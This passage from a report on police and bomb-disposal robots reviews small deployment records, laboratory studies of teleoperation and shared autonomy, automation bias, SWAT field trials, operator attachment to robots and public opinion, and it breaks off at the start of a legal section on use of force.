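Seven uses are too few to establish that something is safe. Suppose that each use has the same chance, *p*, of injuring somebody, and that one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of seven uses in a row without an injury is then (1 − *p*)^7. To find the highest injury rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

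*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

San Francisco's record therefore rules out only injury rates above about 35 per cent per use. The true rate for a small camera robot is probably much lower. But even at a worrying rate of one injury in every 20 uses, the department would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing no injuries in seven uses. To lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, it would need 299 uses without an injury, which would take about 43 years at seven uses a year.

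The calculation also assumes that all uses are alike, which is generous. In Los Angeles, the robot came near a suspect in only two of its four deployments. If the same was true of only two of San Francisco's seven uses, there would be only two cases of that riskier kind of use, and the upper limit on its injury rate would be about 78 per cent. Pooling the agencies' figures would help if they recorded the same things, but San Diego's police gave no injury count for their robots, and the Los Angeles sheriff gave no figure for uses.

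### What the records leave out

More years of these reports would fix the problem of small numbers, but information would still be missing because AB 481 doesn't require agencies to count near misses or equipment failures. If a robot loses its radio link halfway up a staircase and the team sends in a dog instead, the agency may record the incident as one successful use. The gripper camera fault in North Hollywood became public only because the council had asked for separate reports.

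The agencies also do not count wrong identifications. They would have to record what the operator reported and compare it with what officers then found, including in rooms the operator called empty. The thermal camera's correct hint in the Hollywood flat was easy to remember afterwards, but yearly totals do not show when an operator mistakes a warm radiator for a person or misses someone behind a wardrobe.

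The totals for San Francisco and San Diego don't show who ordered each use. The Los Angeles police name the people who approved sending the robot, but this approval came before the operator's choices, such as which door to open or how closely to follow an armed man. None of these agencies records which tasks software performed. For example, the Los Angeles police report that the SWAT team opened a door with the robot, but not whether the operator moved the gripper by hand or let software do it. If a department started using software that labels guns on the operator's screen, its yearly count of robot uses would not show the change.

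The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with similar incidents where police had no robot. San Francisco's police also reported no injuries from about 42 uses of their armoured vehicle. If all seven ThrowBot uses took place during those operations, about 35 operations without a robot also had no reported injuries. Officers also choose when to send a robot. They may save robots for the most dangerous houses, which would make the robots' record look worse than it should, or for calls with plenty of time, which would make it look better.

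The ACLU of Northern California and the American Friends Service Committee recommend that agencies publish a list of incidents and record each robot use in software when it happens. If the lists also covered operations without robots, researchers could compare barricade incidents of similar length, with similar weapons and numbers of people inside. They could then see whether teams with a robot waited longer, entered less often or shot fewer people.

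## Laboratory experiments: remote control, delay and shared autonomy

In laboratory experiments, researchers can have one person repeat a task with different cameras or different amounts of software help, and count the mistakes. Police deployment records lack such comparisons. Most of these experiments involve cups, cylinders or simulated corridors, so they are more informative about steering and grasping than about standoffs.

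### What a camera leaves out

Through a robot camera with a 60-degree field of view, the operator sees a sixth of a full circle and has to turn the camera at least five times to look all the way round a room. By the last turn, the first view is several seconds old. A wider lens reduces the number of turns, but it spreads the same number of pixels over a larger area, so a wire or a knife occupies fewer of them and is harder to recognise.

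A single camera also gives little information about distance. A box 10 centimetres wide at one metre fills as much of the picture as a box 20 centimetres wide at two metres. Tyczka, Wright and colleagues (2012) noted in *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation* that nearly all bomb disposal robots then had only this kind of camera, and that operators judged distance from shadows and similar clues. Operators could also locate an object by touching it with the robot's arm, but that might set off a bomb.

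A stereoscopic display uses two cameras side by side and shows one picture to each eye. An object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the size of that shift, called the disparity, depends on how far away the object is:

*Z* = *f* × *b* / *d*

Here *Z* is the distance, *b* the spacing between the cameras, *f* the focal length in pixels and *d* the disparity in pixels. The disparity is small for distant objects, so a small error in judging it produces a large error in distance. With cameras 6.5 centimetres apart, about the spacing of human eyes, and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, misjudging the disparity by one pixel gives an error of about 1.5 centimetres at one metre but about 25 centimetres at four metres. Stereo should therefore help most when the gripper is close to the package, which is when a mistake is most dangerous.

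In 1989, Drascic, Milgram and Grodski compared stereoscopic and single-camera displays on a teleoperated EOD task and studied how people learned it. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) reports that they found the stereo display made highly repetitive tasks easier even for experienced operators, who might have been expected to judge depth just as well from shadows. Bomb disposal is only partly repetitive, though, because a technician who has practised gripping a bag hundreds of times may still find an unfamiliar device inside the next one.

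Stereoscopic displays have helped with driving too. *Effectiveness of Stereoscopic Displays for Indirect-Vision Driving and Robot Teleoperation* describes a three-part experiment with a simulated vehicle and a real robot, in which people finished significantly faster and navigated more accurately with a three-dimensional display than with a flat one. But immersive displays can make people feel sick, a problem that *Evaluation of Immersive Teleoperation Systems using Standardized Tasks and Measurements* (2020) mentions in connection with bomb disposal. This would be a serious problem for an operator who may have to watch a doorway for two hours.

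### Delay and workload

Even a perfect picture is slightly out of date when it arrives, and the operator's command takes time to travel back. In the meantime, the robot covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the total delay. Suppose a robot is driving at one metre a second, and the delays from camera to screen and from joystick to motors add up to half a second. After an obstacle comes into view, the robot travels half a metre before a stop command takes effect, even if the operator reacts instantly. An ordinary reaction time of a quarter of a second adds another 25 centimetres, and braking adds more.

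Slowing the robot from 1 metre a second to 0.2 cuts the distance it travels during the delay from half a metre to 10 centimetres. But a 30-metre corridor then takes two and a half minutes instead of 30 seconds.

Delay also makes steering unstable. An operator who turns left and sees no change on the screen is tempted to turn further, and by the time the picture catches up, the robot has turned too far. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the automation scale described earlier, and William Ferrell studied this with remote arms in the 1960s. With delays of a second or more, people tended to move the arm a little, stop, wait for the picture and then move again. This is slow, since a job that needs 40 small movements takes at least 40 seconds longer with a one-second delay. It is also safe only if nothing else moves, because a person can cross a room while the operator waits.

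Recent experiments on software assistance have mostly left out delay. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, warn that direct control gets worse and less stable as delays grow, but they didn't vary the delay. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a command took about 15 milliseconds to get from the controller to the robot, long enough for a robot moving at one metre a second to travel 1.5 centimetres. The 15 milliseconds exclude the time the video took to reach the screen, but the connection was still probably much better than a radio link through a concrete wall.

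Controlling an arm is also tiring. Many robot arms can move in six ways (three directions and three rotations), but an ordinary joystick has only two axes. In experiments reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people using such a joystick had to press a button to switch between three modes, each controlling two of the six movements. They had to keep track of the current mode as well as the arm's position.

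Researchers commonly measure this burden with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt, often from 0 to 100. Someone can feel relaxed while making a serious mistake, so a low rating doesn't show that the operator performed well. Operators in the field also have duties besides driving. Chiou and colleagues note that rescue-robot operators have to stop driving to pass information to their team, and a SWAT operator has to do the same when a commander radios to ask what the robot can see.

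### When the operator and the software both steer

Shared autonomy is meant to reduce this burden. In its simplest form, called blending, the control system takes a weighted average of two commands:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × operator command + *a* × software command

The robot carries out the command *u*, and *a* is the software's share of control, from 0 (operator alone) to 1 (software alone). When the two commands roughly agree, the software steadies the operator's movements. For example, it straightens the arm's path as the operator steers it towards a handle.

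It is different when they disagree. Suppose the operator commands 10 centimetres a second to the left, the software commands 10 centimetres a second to the right, and *a* is 0.7. Counting movement to the right as positive, the result is:

*u* = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = −3 + 7 = 4

The arm moves right at 4 centimetres a second while the operator is pushing left. A human is in the loop in the sense that the operator's command enters the calculation at every step, but the software overrides that command. To hold the arm still, the operator would have to command more than 23 centimetres a second to the left. If the joystick's maximum is 10, the operator can't stop the arm with the joystick, so it is debatable how far they are responsible for whatever the arm hits.

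Even an equal split between operator and software can cause a collision. If a glass bottle stands between the gripper and its target, the operator may steer left round it while the software steers right. Either path would avoid the bottle, but their average runs into it. Javdani and colleagues identify this as a basic weakness of blending, because the system combines two separate decisions without checking what the combination will do.

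Designers often vary *a* according to how confident the software is about the operator's goal. The operator then loses the most control when the software is most confident, even if it is wrong. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes people who "fight" the software in this situation, which makes their work harder than it would be without help.

Help can also come too late. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 people to position a robot's fork above one of three bites of food. They compared their own method with direct control, full autonomy and blending. Their method moved the fork towards all three bites until the person's movements showed which one they wanted. For 69 per cent of the time, the blending software couldn't confidently predict the person's choice. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start, before most of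 the help arrived. The researchers found no significant difference in success or speed between blending and direct control.

People succeeded more often and finished faster with the new method than with blending or direct control, but they felt less in control. In a separate grasping experiment with ten people, one participant said of the same method that "it has a mind of its own". The method also had a fault that would be serious in bomb disposal. When the software got the location of a bite slightly wrong and the person tried to correct the fork, the software kept pushing the fork back to the wrong place.

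Several participants criticised the algorithm after failures with full autonomy, but when they shared control with the software, they didn't blame it, even for misalignments it caused. The tasks were trivial, so this may not carry over to real accidents. If it does, an operator's report of an accident could understate the software's role, and investigators would need a recording of both the operator's and the software's commands.

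### Taking turns and approving plans

The operator and the software can also take turns instead of blending, so that *a* switches between 0 and 1. Another alternative is supervisory approval, in which the software plans a whole movement and shows it to the operator, and the robot moves only after the operator approves.

| Method | Who moves the robot | If operator and software disagree | Effect of delay |
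|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | Both at once | The average decides, so the operator can lose | The operator may be correcting an outdated movement |
| Taking turns | One at a time | Whoever has control decides | Same as direct control while the operator is driving |
| Supervisory approval | The software, after approval | The operator rejects or changes the plan | The operator needn't hurry, but the scene can change after approval |

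When the operator and the software take turns controlling the robot, it matters who can switch control. If the software can, it might take over just as the operator is steering around something the software has not detected. This cannot happen if only the operator can switch.

Supervisory approval fits the idea of a human in the loop best, because a person sees each plan before the robot carries it out. But each approval covers an entire movement, so someone has to be ready to stop the arm if, for example, a package starts to slip halfway through. This makes supervisory approval far better suited to handling a bag in an empty car park than to working in a room with a frightened man.

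### Expert operators and suggested movements

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested supervisory approval on twelve people who were already skilled at operating robots. Six were experts in bomb disposal, including three professional EOD technicians. The other six had operated robots for MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a Pentagon competition for disaster-response robots. They worked with a two-armed robot that they couldn't see directly, using four interfaces:

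- **Replica arms.** The operator moved a small copy of the robot's arms, the robot copied the movement, and four cameras showed the result.
- **Replica arms with a 3D view.** The screen also showed a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from a laser scanner.
- **Virtual hands.** The operator placed the robot's hands in the 3D model, then watched an animation of the planned movement and approved or rejected it.
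- **Suggested movements.** The software proposed each movement itself, and the operator could approve it or go back to placing the hands.

The three tasks were to put a cylinder in a container, to hold a box steady with one hand while pulling a cylinder out with the other, and to open a cabinet and press a button inside. Each person completed every task twice with each interface, for a total of 288 runs.

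With suggested movements, operators took about as long as they did with the replica arms, but they knocked into the target less often than with any other interface. (The paper's main text and its supplement give different p-values for the collisions, but all are below 0.05.) Operators also reported a lower overall workload. Earlier studies, by contrast, had mostly found that more help from software made people more accurate but slower.

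Placing virtual hands took longest. The bomb disposal experts were significantly slower at it than the competition team, who had used the same software before. The researchers found no such difference with suggested movements and called that method a "performance equalizer". But with only six people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Using the 3D view with the replica arms slowed people down without a detectable gain in accuracy, though they described the view as very informative. The researchers suspect that adjusting the view while holding the replica arms was too awkward. A stereo display avoids this problem because the operator doesn't have to rotate the view.

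The suggestions worked partly because the software had learned the tasks from human demonstrations and the objects started in the same places every time. An improvised bomb may be unlike anything anyone has demonstrated, and its maker may have built it to defeat the usual procedure. The researchers also collected two successful runs of each task, so the study doesn't show how often operators failed with each interface. The replica arms were probably better than the controls bomb squads have, since field operators usually move one joint at a time with switches and joysticks.

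People got faster when they repeated a task with the same interface, but this improvement didn't carry over to the other interfaces. A bomb squad that switches controllers should probably expect its experienced operators to be slow for a while.

### Learning when to let the robot drive

Chiou and colleagues studied switching control between a human operator and software, using 20 participants and a simulated wheeled robot. Participants drove the robot through a 24-by-24-metre arena to find a disaster victim, then drove it back. They could steer with a joystick or click on a point on a map and let the software drive there. Ten participants made every switch between these modes themselves. For the other ten, the software could also switch modes if the robot was progressing more slowly than an expert would.

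The researchers disrupted each trip in two ways. For 30 seconds, noise in the robot's laser scanner made the software's navigation worse. For another 30 seconds, the participant had to say aloud whether pairs of shapes on a second screen were identical, and to prioritize this over driving. Before the trips, every participant had trained for 20 to 25 minutes and passed an obstacle course without a collision.

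Over five trips, the average time fell from 291 to 280 seconds in the group that controlled the switching, and from 292 to 282 seconds in the other. The groups did not differ significantly. People were still improving when the experiment ended after about 75 minutes. Neither group matched an experienced member of the research team, who took 273 and 272 seconds. Real incidents can leave even less time for practice. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators in protective clothing had to learn on the job how to open doors and climb rubble with their robots.

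The few collisions all happened during manual driving, but people may have taken over in the most awkward places or when scanner noise was disrupting the software. Anyone would be likely to hit something at those moments, so the collisions don't prove that the software drove better.

The group whose software could switch by itself improved on the shape task, from 74 per cent accuracy before driving to 87 per cent on the fifth trip. Chiou and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to rely on the software and could attend to the shapes. Ordinary practice could also explain much of the gain, because this group started with a lower score than the other group, which stayed at about 84 per cent.

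Participants let the software drive about 70 to 85 per cent of the time. The experienced operator used it roughly 60 per cent of the time and finished sooner. One person is very weak evidence, but the result suggests that part of the skill is knowing when to take over.

### Steering a pretrained model

The newest of the three studies uses a different kind of software, a vision-language-action model. Such a model learns from large collections of robot data, then turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, so nobody has to program the steps of each task. These models are still unreliable when the scene differs from their training. In one simulated test by Zhou and colleagues, the model had to put cream cheese in a basket. It succeeded only 23 per cent of the time when they moved the cheese at least 15 centimetres from its position in the training data.

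The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, let a person correct the model with a gamepad and compared three ways of setting *a* whenever the person touched the controls:

- **Takeover.** The software's share dropped to 0, so the person had complete control.
- **Equal blending.** The software kept a share of 0.5.
- **Agreement-based blending.** The share depended on the angle θ between the two commands, according to *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

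The agreement formula gives the software almost full control when its command and the operator's point the same way, and half when they are at right angles. When they are directly opposed, the software's share falls to about 0.002. In the earlier example, the arm would move left at almost 10 centimetres a second, as the operator wanted, instead of right at 4.

Fourteen people took part, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. They made three attempts at each task with each method. The tasks with the real arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, and an attempt ended as soon as an object fell over.

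| Method | Success in simulation | Success with real robot | Workload with real robot (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | Not applicable |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |

On the real robot, a person and the software together did much better than either alone, and the person was active less than half the time. (The percentages need some caution. Thirteen people making six attempts each would give 78 attempts per method, and no whole number of successes out of 78 comes to 77.4 per cent, so the paper may have counted attempts in some other way.)

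Takeover, a form of taking turns in which the software cannot overrule an active operator, had the best result on the real robot. So this study gives no reason to think that operators must give up authority to benefit from the software. However, the researchers compared each method only with unaided control, so the gap between takeover and blending could be due to chance.

Equal blending did no better in simulation than a person alone. One task required people to push against the software for a long time, and at *a* = 0.5 two equal and opposite commands cancel out.

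Two features of the design were acceptable for stacking cups but would need to change before anyone used it near a bomb. When the person let go of the stick, the software took full control, whereas in ordinary teleoperation letting go normally stops the arm. A technician who let go because something looked wrong would therefore give the software control of the arm. The person could also open or close the gripper, but on the real robot the software could change it again after five seconds, so it could release a suspected bomb that the technician was still holding.

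Experienced users also benefited less. In ten simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time alone and 92.6 to 97.4 per cent with the software, though the shared methods were much faster. With a real robot in the same room, an expert closed a drawer on every attempt alone but on only 80 per cent of attempts when control was blended equally with the software. A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms succeeded equally often on real hardware with or without the software, and he preferred to control the arm himself. Bomb technicians have more in common with these experts than with the volunteers whose success rate doubled, so the software may mainly make them faster.

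Zhou and colleagues also describe another 2026 system, Assistron, which combines a person's commands with the same type of model and identifies the phases of a task in which it needs human help. The operator would not have to watch constantly, but the software would decide when to consult a person. It would therefore have to detect its own errors, and it would miss those it made with high confidence.

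### Automation bias

An operator who is free to reject a computer's suggestions can still give up control by accepting them too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, or to miss something because the computer didn't flag it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had a monitoring aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, they were more likely to miss it than participants without an aid. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

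Training doesn't necessarily fix this. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were most prone to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If bomb technicians behave the same way, a half-day course on a new tool might make them more trusting.

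None of the three robot studies measured automation bias. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues counted collisions and failed grasps, but not how often an operator approved a bad plan. Chiou and colleagues made their software less reliable for part of each trip, but they had told participants to expect it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal that an operator approves suggestions without checking them. If one suggestion in 50 is bad, an operator who sees 24 suggestions has a 62 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62). Someone who approves everything would then score as well as someone who checks everything, and would probably be faster. To tell them apart, researchers have to plant bad suggestions and count how many each operator accepts.

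The same applies to the software that armies are now testing for X-ray images and minefields. If a scanner highlights one battery and misses another, tests should measure how often technicians still find the second battery, and how often the same technicians would find it with no highlighting. The detection rate of the software alone doesn't measure how technicians perform with it.

### From cups and cylinders to a standoff

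The papers on the three main studies identify only three of their 46 participants as professional bomb technicians, and none as SWAT officers. Researchers have run exercises with real tactical teams, but the best measurements of shared autonomy come mainly from people outside these professions.

Nobody in these laboratories was in danger. If an operator closed the gripper on empty air, the researchers recorded a repeated grasp, but with the same mistake near a bomb, the gripper could brush a wire. Fear might make operators more careful with the software's suggestions, or it might make them approve the first plan that looks reasonable. We can't tell which is more likely from experiments with cups.

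The experiments also didn't include people who resisted the robot, by throwing a sheet over its camera, as the man in Lubbock did, or by hiding in a cupboard until it had passed. People's behaviour affects the software as well as the operator. The method of Javdani and colleagues assumes that the operator's goal stays the same throughout the task, which is reasonable for someone reaching for a piece of food. In a standoff, the operator may be driving towards a doorway when a child appears in it, and the goal suddenly changes. Software that had just assigned a high probability to the doorway as the goal would then help drive the robot towards the child.

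The experiments differ most from real operations in that no participant had to make a decision about force. Each task had a correct result that everyone could see, such as a stacked cup or a lit button. A commander deciding whether to breach a door has no such result to aim for, and may never learn whether waiting another hour would have worked. The role-player exercise suggested earlier would be closer to a real operation if the commander had to make that decision and software sometimes labelled a harmless object as a weapon. The researchers would record how often the wrong label changed the decision, and whether the operator told the commander that the label came from software.

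## Field trials, operator interviews and public surveys

Trials with working SWAT teams can show whether officers think a robot is worth the trouble, because a team can choose not to use it, while laboratory volunteers have to. Researchers in the United States and Sweden studied such teams between about 2002 and 2017. Robots have improved since then, and some of the officers' complaints about batteries and screens are out of date. Their views on what a robot is for are probably less dated.

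### What SWAT teams wanted from a robot

Early work at Stanford University partly used police as a model for robots. Jones and Hinds watched how SWAT team leaders maintain "common ground", a shared understanding of the situation, among officers spread around a site. They then used the same principles to design a system for coordinating several robots.

Jones, Rock and colleagues (2002), in *Autonomous Robots in SWAT Applications*, also reported that teams survey the scene in detail before a planned operation. Lundberg and Christensen (2007), in *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*, found that police in Stockholm do the same. A robot's camera should therefore help most when police respond to a crime in progress and haven't had time to study the building. In Stockholm, those calls were more common than planned operations.

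A US Navy laboratory learned what users wanted while trying to find buyers for the URBOT, a tracked robot it had built for Army engineers to search tunnels and sewers. The original design had more autonomy, but the Army asked the developers to remove it, according to *MPRS (URBOT) Commercialization*, a 2003 market study by Ciccimaro, Baker and colleagues. In a tunnel, the robot had to move slowly and stop often so that the operator could check the video for tripwires. Software that drove faster would not have helped, because looking took up most of the time. Researchers could easily miss this in an experiment that scores people on how quickly they finish a course.

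The developers also interviewed county SWAT teams, but don't say how many. The teams mainly wanted a robot that would let them talk to a barricaded suspect, preferably without the suspect having to pick up a phone or press a button. They disliked the URBOT's menus, because an operator scrolling through them could choose the wrong function, and asked for one button, switch or knob per function. They wanted the option of a cable as well as radio, so they could drag a stuck robot back. They saw delivering chemical agents as a useful extra.

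The robots had a lot of trouble in ordinary houses. Shag carpet gripped the tracks and made turning hard, and dirty clothes jammed the sprockets. The Los Angeles SWAT team then used two robots. One was too large for the middle of a winding staircase, and the other would flip over unless the operator drove it downstairs backwards. The URBOT could keep driving upside down, which impressed the officers, but it weighed 65 pounds, so throwing it through a window or over a wall took two people, who would both be exposed while doing it.

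The URBOT's developers wanted to sell it, so their report of how much officers liked it deserves some suspicion. The complaints they reported are more credible because they make the robot harder to sell. The developers also wrote that buyers were reluctant to pay more for a robot than for a squad car. The URBOT cost around $70,000, and a squad car then cost about $30,000. The officers who would use the robot cared less about the price, since a robot that "takes a bullet" has done its job.

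No single robot could do everything these teams wanted, and the interviewed officers accepted that they might need both a throwable robot and a larger one. In *Evaluation of robot deployment in live missions*, Lundberg, Reinhold and Christensen (2007) compared the needs of soldiers, police and firefighters, and likewise thought two or three sizes would be necessary.

### Five months in Stockholm

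Lundberg and Christensen lent a PackBot Scout to one of the Stockholm SWAT unit's eight teams from December 2006 to May 2007. The officers got a day's training and could then use the robot however they liked. Two of them became its operators and practised about once a week, mostly mapping unfamiliar premises and locating people inside.

The team decided to bring the robot on missions with five or more officers, which were about half of all missions. On smaller missions, they felt they couldn't spare anyone to drive it, and their jeep had little room for it. A robot that needs constant driving may therefore not make up for a shortage of officers.

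In five months the team used the robot on one real mission, after a suspected bomb was found on a staircase outside a flat that housed people under protection. The team used it to watch the object and, when the bomb squad arrived, to give the technicians a first look. A technician in a bomb suit still took the greatest risk by going up to the object, while the others followed his progress on the robot's video. The robot also had difficulty with the staircase, which was spiral.

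From this single use, Lundberg and Christensen estimated that the whole unit would use a robot about 20 times a year. The robot had been available for roughly a tenth of the unit's working time, so the trial was equivalent to about half a month of full coverage, and one use in half a month is 24 a year. But if uses happen independently at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from less than one use a year to more than 130. One of the operators guessed about once a week.

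Both operators thought the robot would be most useful in negotiations. It could bring the suspect a phone and then food or cigarettes, and collect weapons if he surrendered. On each trip, its camera would show police how he was behaving, how he was armed and whether he had hostages. The researchers call the delivery an "excuse" to communicate and observe at the same time. This may be a sensible tactic, but a suspect who realises that the robot is observing him could refuse the next delivery.

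The operators wanted modest improvements: two-way audio, a camera that could pan and tilt, a rear view and lit keys for working in the dark. They also suggested having the robot relieve officers by watching a door for hours. They wanted software to automate this dull task by detecting movement, since people can't reliably watch a screen for that long.

*Results from a long-term study of a portable field robot* (Lundberg, Reinhold and Christensen, 2007) describes an army company specialising in urban operations that had tested the same model. The soldiers wanted the robot to draw maps automatically. The Stockholm operators had a small whiteboard attached to the control unit for sketching the rooms they had explored. The two groups disagreed on many other points.

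| Question | Stockholm SWAT operators | Army company |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Negotiation and long surveillance | Lower risk to soldiers |
| Exploring an area with an opponent inside | Unlikely use | One of the main uses |
| Lethal weapons on the robot | No interest | Strong interest |
| Compared with night-vision goggles | Less useful | As useful |
| Main drawback | More equipment to maintain, carry and train with | Slows the unit down |

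According to Lundberg and colleagues, the soldiers also thought the robot could set off or disrupt roadside bombs and place explosive charges against doors, and they were willing to use it against people too. The police operators ruled out lethal force because Sweden restricts police violence. Both groups used the same machine, so the difference probably reflects their jobs and the law they worked under far more than the technology. But the police answers came from only two operators, both on the same team.

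The police operators didn't expect the robot to make them much safer. They said their work was most life-threatening during emergency driving and car chases, and that mission commanders usually acted to protect suspects and bystanders long before the officers felt endangered. Lundberg and Christensen suspect that bravado in SWAT culture may explain some of this. Even so, manufacturers' main argument for police robots is that they protect officers, and the two officers who had used this one for five months were not persuaded.

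Their commanders' restrictions bothered the operators most. In Stockholm, the police chief had to approve the use of distractions such as tear gas or shock grenades. During the trial, the researchers fitted the robot with a siren that is intolerable to unprotected ears. The officers liked it partly because a less violent device might face fewer restrictions. The siren could save lives if it replaces a grenade, but it could also lead police to use force on people they would otherwise have kept talking to.

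In a mock hostage-taking, the officer playing the hostage-taker shot at the attacking police despite the siren, while the officer playing the hostage put his fingers in his ears. The test shows that the siren can fail to stop someone from shooting and that it affects the hostage too, but one staged test can't show how a frightened man would react.

The robot never encountered a suspect during the trial. The researchers thought the most important open question was how people react to meeting a robot, and that training could hardly answer it. The study had no measurements to compare with the interviews, and the Swedish Armed Forces supported it financially.

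### First through the door

The American researchers Bethel, Carruth and Garrison (*Discoveries from integrating robots into SWAT team training exercises*, 2012) ran two field evaluations to compare a ground robot entering first in a SWAT team's line, at "point", with one entering last, as rear guard. Officers preferred the robot at point, where they rated it more trustworthy, cooperative and helpful. They also said they felt less stressed and pressured than when it followed them.

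The result makes sense, since a robot in front can show officers a room before they enter it, while one behind them is presumably one more thing to track. But the ratings measure only how officers felt. Feeling calmer behind a robot is good when its operator has seen everyone in the room, but it becomes dangerous if the operator has missed someone standing behind the door. Researchers could find out which happens more often by running role-player exercises like those suggested earlier and counting the people a team missed with and without the robot.

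On the questionnaires, officers gave two robots similar ratings in the point position, but in discussions afterwards they strongly preferred the Husky A200, which was more rugged and reliable but slower. A few outspoken officers may have dominated the discussions, or the questionnaires may not have covered what officers cared about. A purchaser who read only the survey results could have concluded that the choice of robot didn't matter.

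Inside Unmanned Systems' *Using Ground Robots for a Tactical Advantage* (2015) reported that Bethel, who is at Mississippi State University, had worked with the police in Starkville, Mississippi, for four years. She spent the first year observing officers and asking how a robot could help, and the department then used robots in its training for three years. Working this closely with a team is a good way to find out what it needs, but it also makes officers more likely to be polite about the robot, since they know the person who is building it.

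Some of the later work in Starkville concerned the controls. In *Implementing English Speech Interface to Jaguar Robot for SWAT Training*, Pleva, Juhar and colleagues (2017) developed spoken commands for a robot that the town's SWAT team used in training. Speech could free the operator's hands, but officers on a raid also shout at suspects and at each other, so the software would have to distinguish "get back" shouted at a suspect from a command to the robot. In *Challenges with the Integration of Robotics into Tactical Team Operations*, Carruth and Bethel (2017) still saw large research problems in making robots part of a tactical team.

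### Names, funerals and the decision to risk a robot

A bomb technician who grows fond of a robot might hesitate to send it towards a bomb, and a person might end up going instead. To explore this possibility, Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal personnel about the robots they worked with (*The Quiet Professional*, 2013). The 22 men and one woman came from every branch of the military, according to Armstrong (*Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*).

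All of the operators Carpenter interviewed defined the robot as a tool. Many had named theirs, usually after a celebrity or their current wife or girlfriend, and some had painted the name on its side. When a robot blew up, they were mostly angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also described a sense of loss. Carpenter recalled that people would explain how important the tool was and then add "poor little guy", or mention that they had held a funeral for it.

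Humour may explain much of this. Carpenter reports that the technicians attributed it partly to jokes, boredom, loneliness and the habits of a small team, as well as to their age and how long they had worked with a particular robot. They rarely said the robot had the qualities of a good human teammate. Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". In University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*, she said that the technicians clearly saw the robot as an important tool and "yet they still struggled with how to interact with it".

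Some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves. A few technicians said they could tell who was driving by the way a robot moved, and some operators felt that the robot's mechanical faults reflected badly on them. This sense of identification might influence decisions more than affection for the robot does. An operator who is embarrassed by a clumsy robot could be tempted to walk up and do the job by hand, or be slow to tell the commander that the camera picture is poor.

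The technicians said that the chance of losing a robot didn't affect whether they sent it into danger. Carpenter was less sure, arguing that "if you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making". Her interviews can't settle the matter, because people often don't know what influenced a decision, and few bomb technicians would want to admit that they had put a colleague at risk to spare a machine. But the technicians had experience of deciding when to send in a robot, while Carpenter was making a general prediction and hadn't observed attachment affecting their decisions.

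Mission records would be better evidence. If attachment matters, they should show that teams are less willing to send a robot they have named and used for a year than a new one of the same model against similar bombs. Researchers would also have to account for money and availability, because a team with one robot left has a good reason to be careful with it. Carpenter was also concerned that robots shaped like people or animals would attract more affection. Massachusetts troopers nicknamed their robot dog Roscoe but were evidently still willing to risk it.

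### What the public would accept

Police may send a robot to confront members of the public. CJTTEC lists the public's concerns about police robot dogs as weaponization, privacy and surveillance, and the over-policing of marginalized neighbourhoods. It advises departments to work out with the community what a robot is for and when they would use it. Its list doesn't show how many people share these concerns, or whether someone who objects to an armed robot would also object to one that carries a telephone.

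A survey could measure public support for police robots, but the result would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who says yes to "Should police use robots in dangerous situations?" may be thinking of a bomb in an empty car park. Researchers could instead give each respondent one short story, chosen at random, in which a robot disrupts a bomb, blows open the door of an occupied house or fires on a gunman. In half of the stories, an operator would give the command, and in the other half, software would. With random assignment, a clear difference between the groups' answers would be due to the robot's target or to whether an operator or software gave the command.

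Even a well-designed survey would record opinions about situations that almost none of the respondents had faced. Respondents usually learn from the question that a man is armed and alone in the room, but police often don't know either of these things. Their answers might change if they read that the operator had only a blurred picture, or that the man's mother was waiting outside.

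## Court decisions: force against people, homes and property

Judges review force afterward, but they must judge it by what the officers knew at the time. American courts have no separate law for police robots. If police used one on a person, judges would start from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Killing a suspect counts as seizing him, and driving a robot with a camera into his home will usually count as searching it. If police wreck the house of somebody who did nothing wrong, the owner may also turn to the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

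### The test for force against a person

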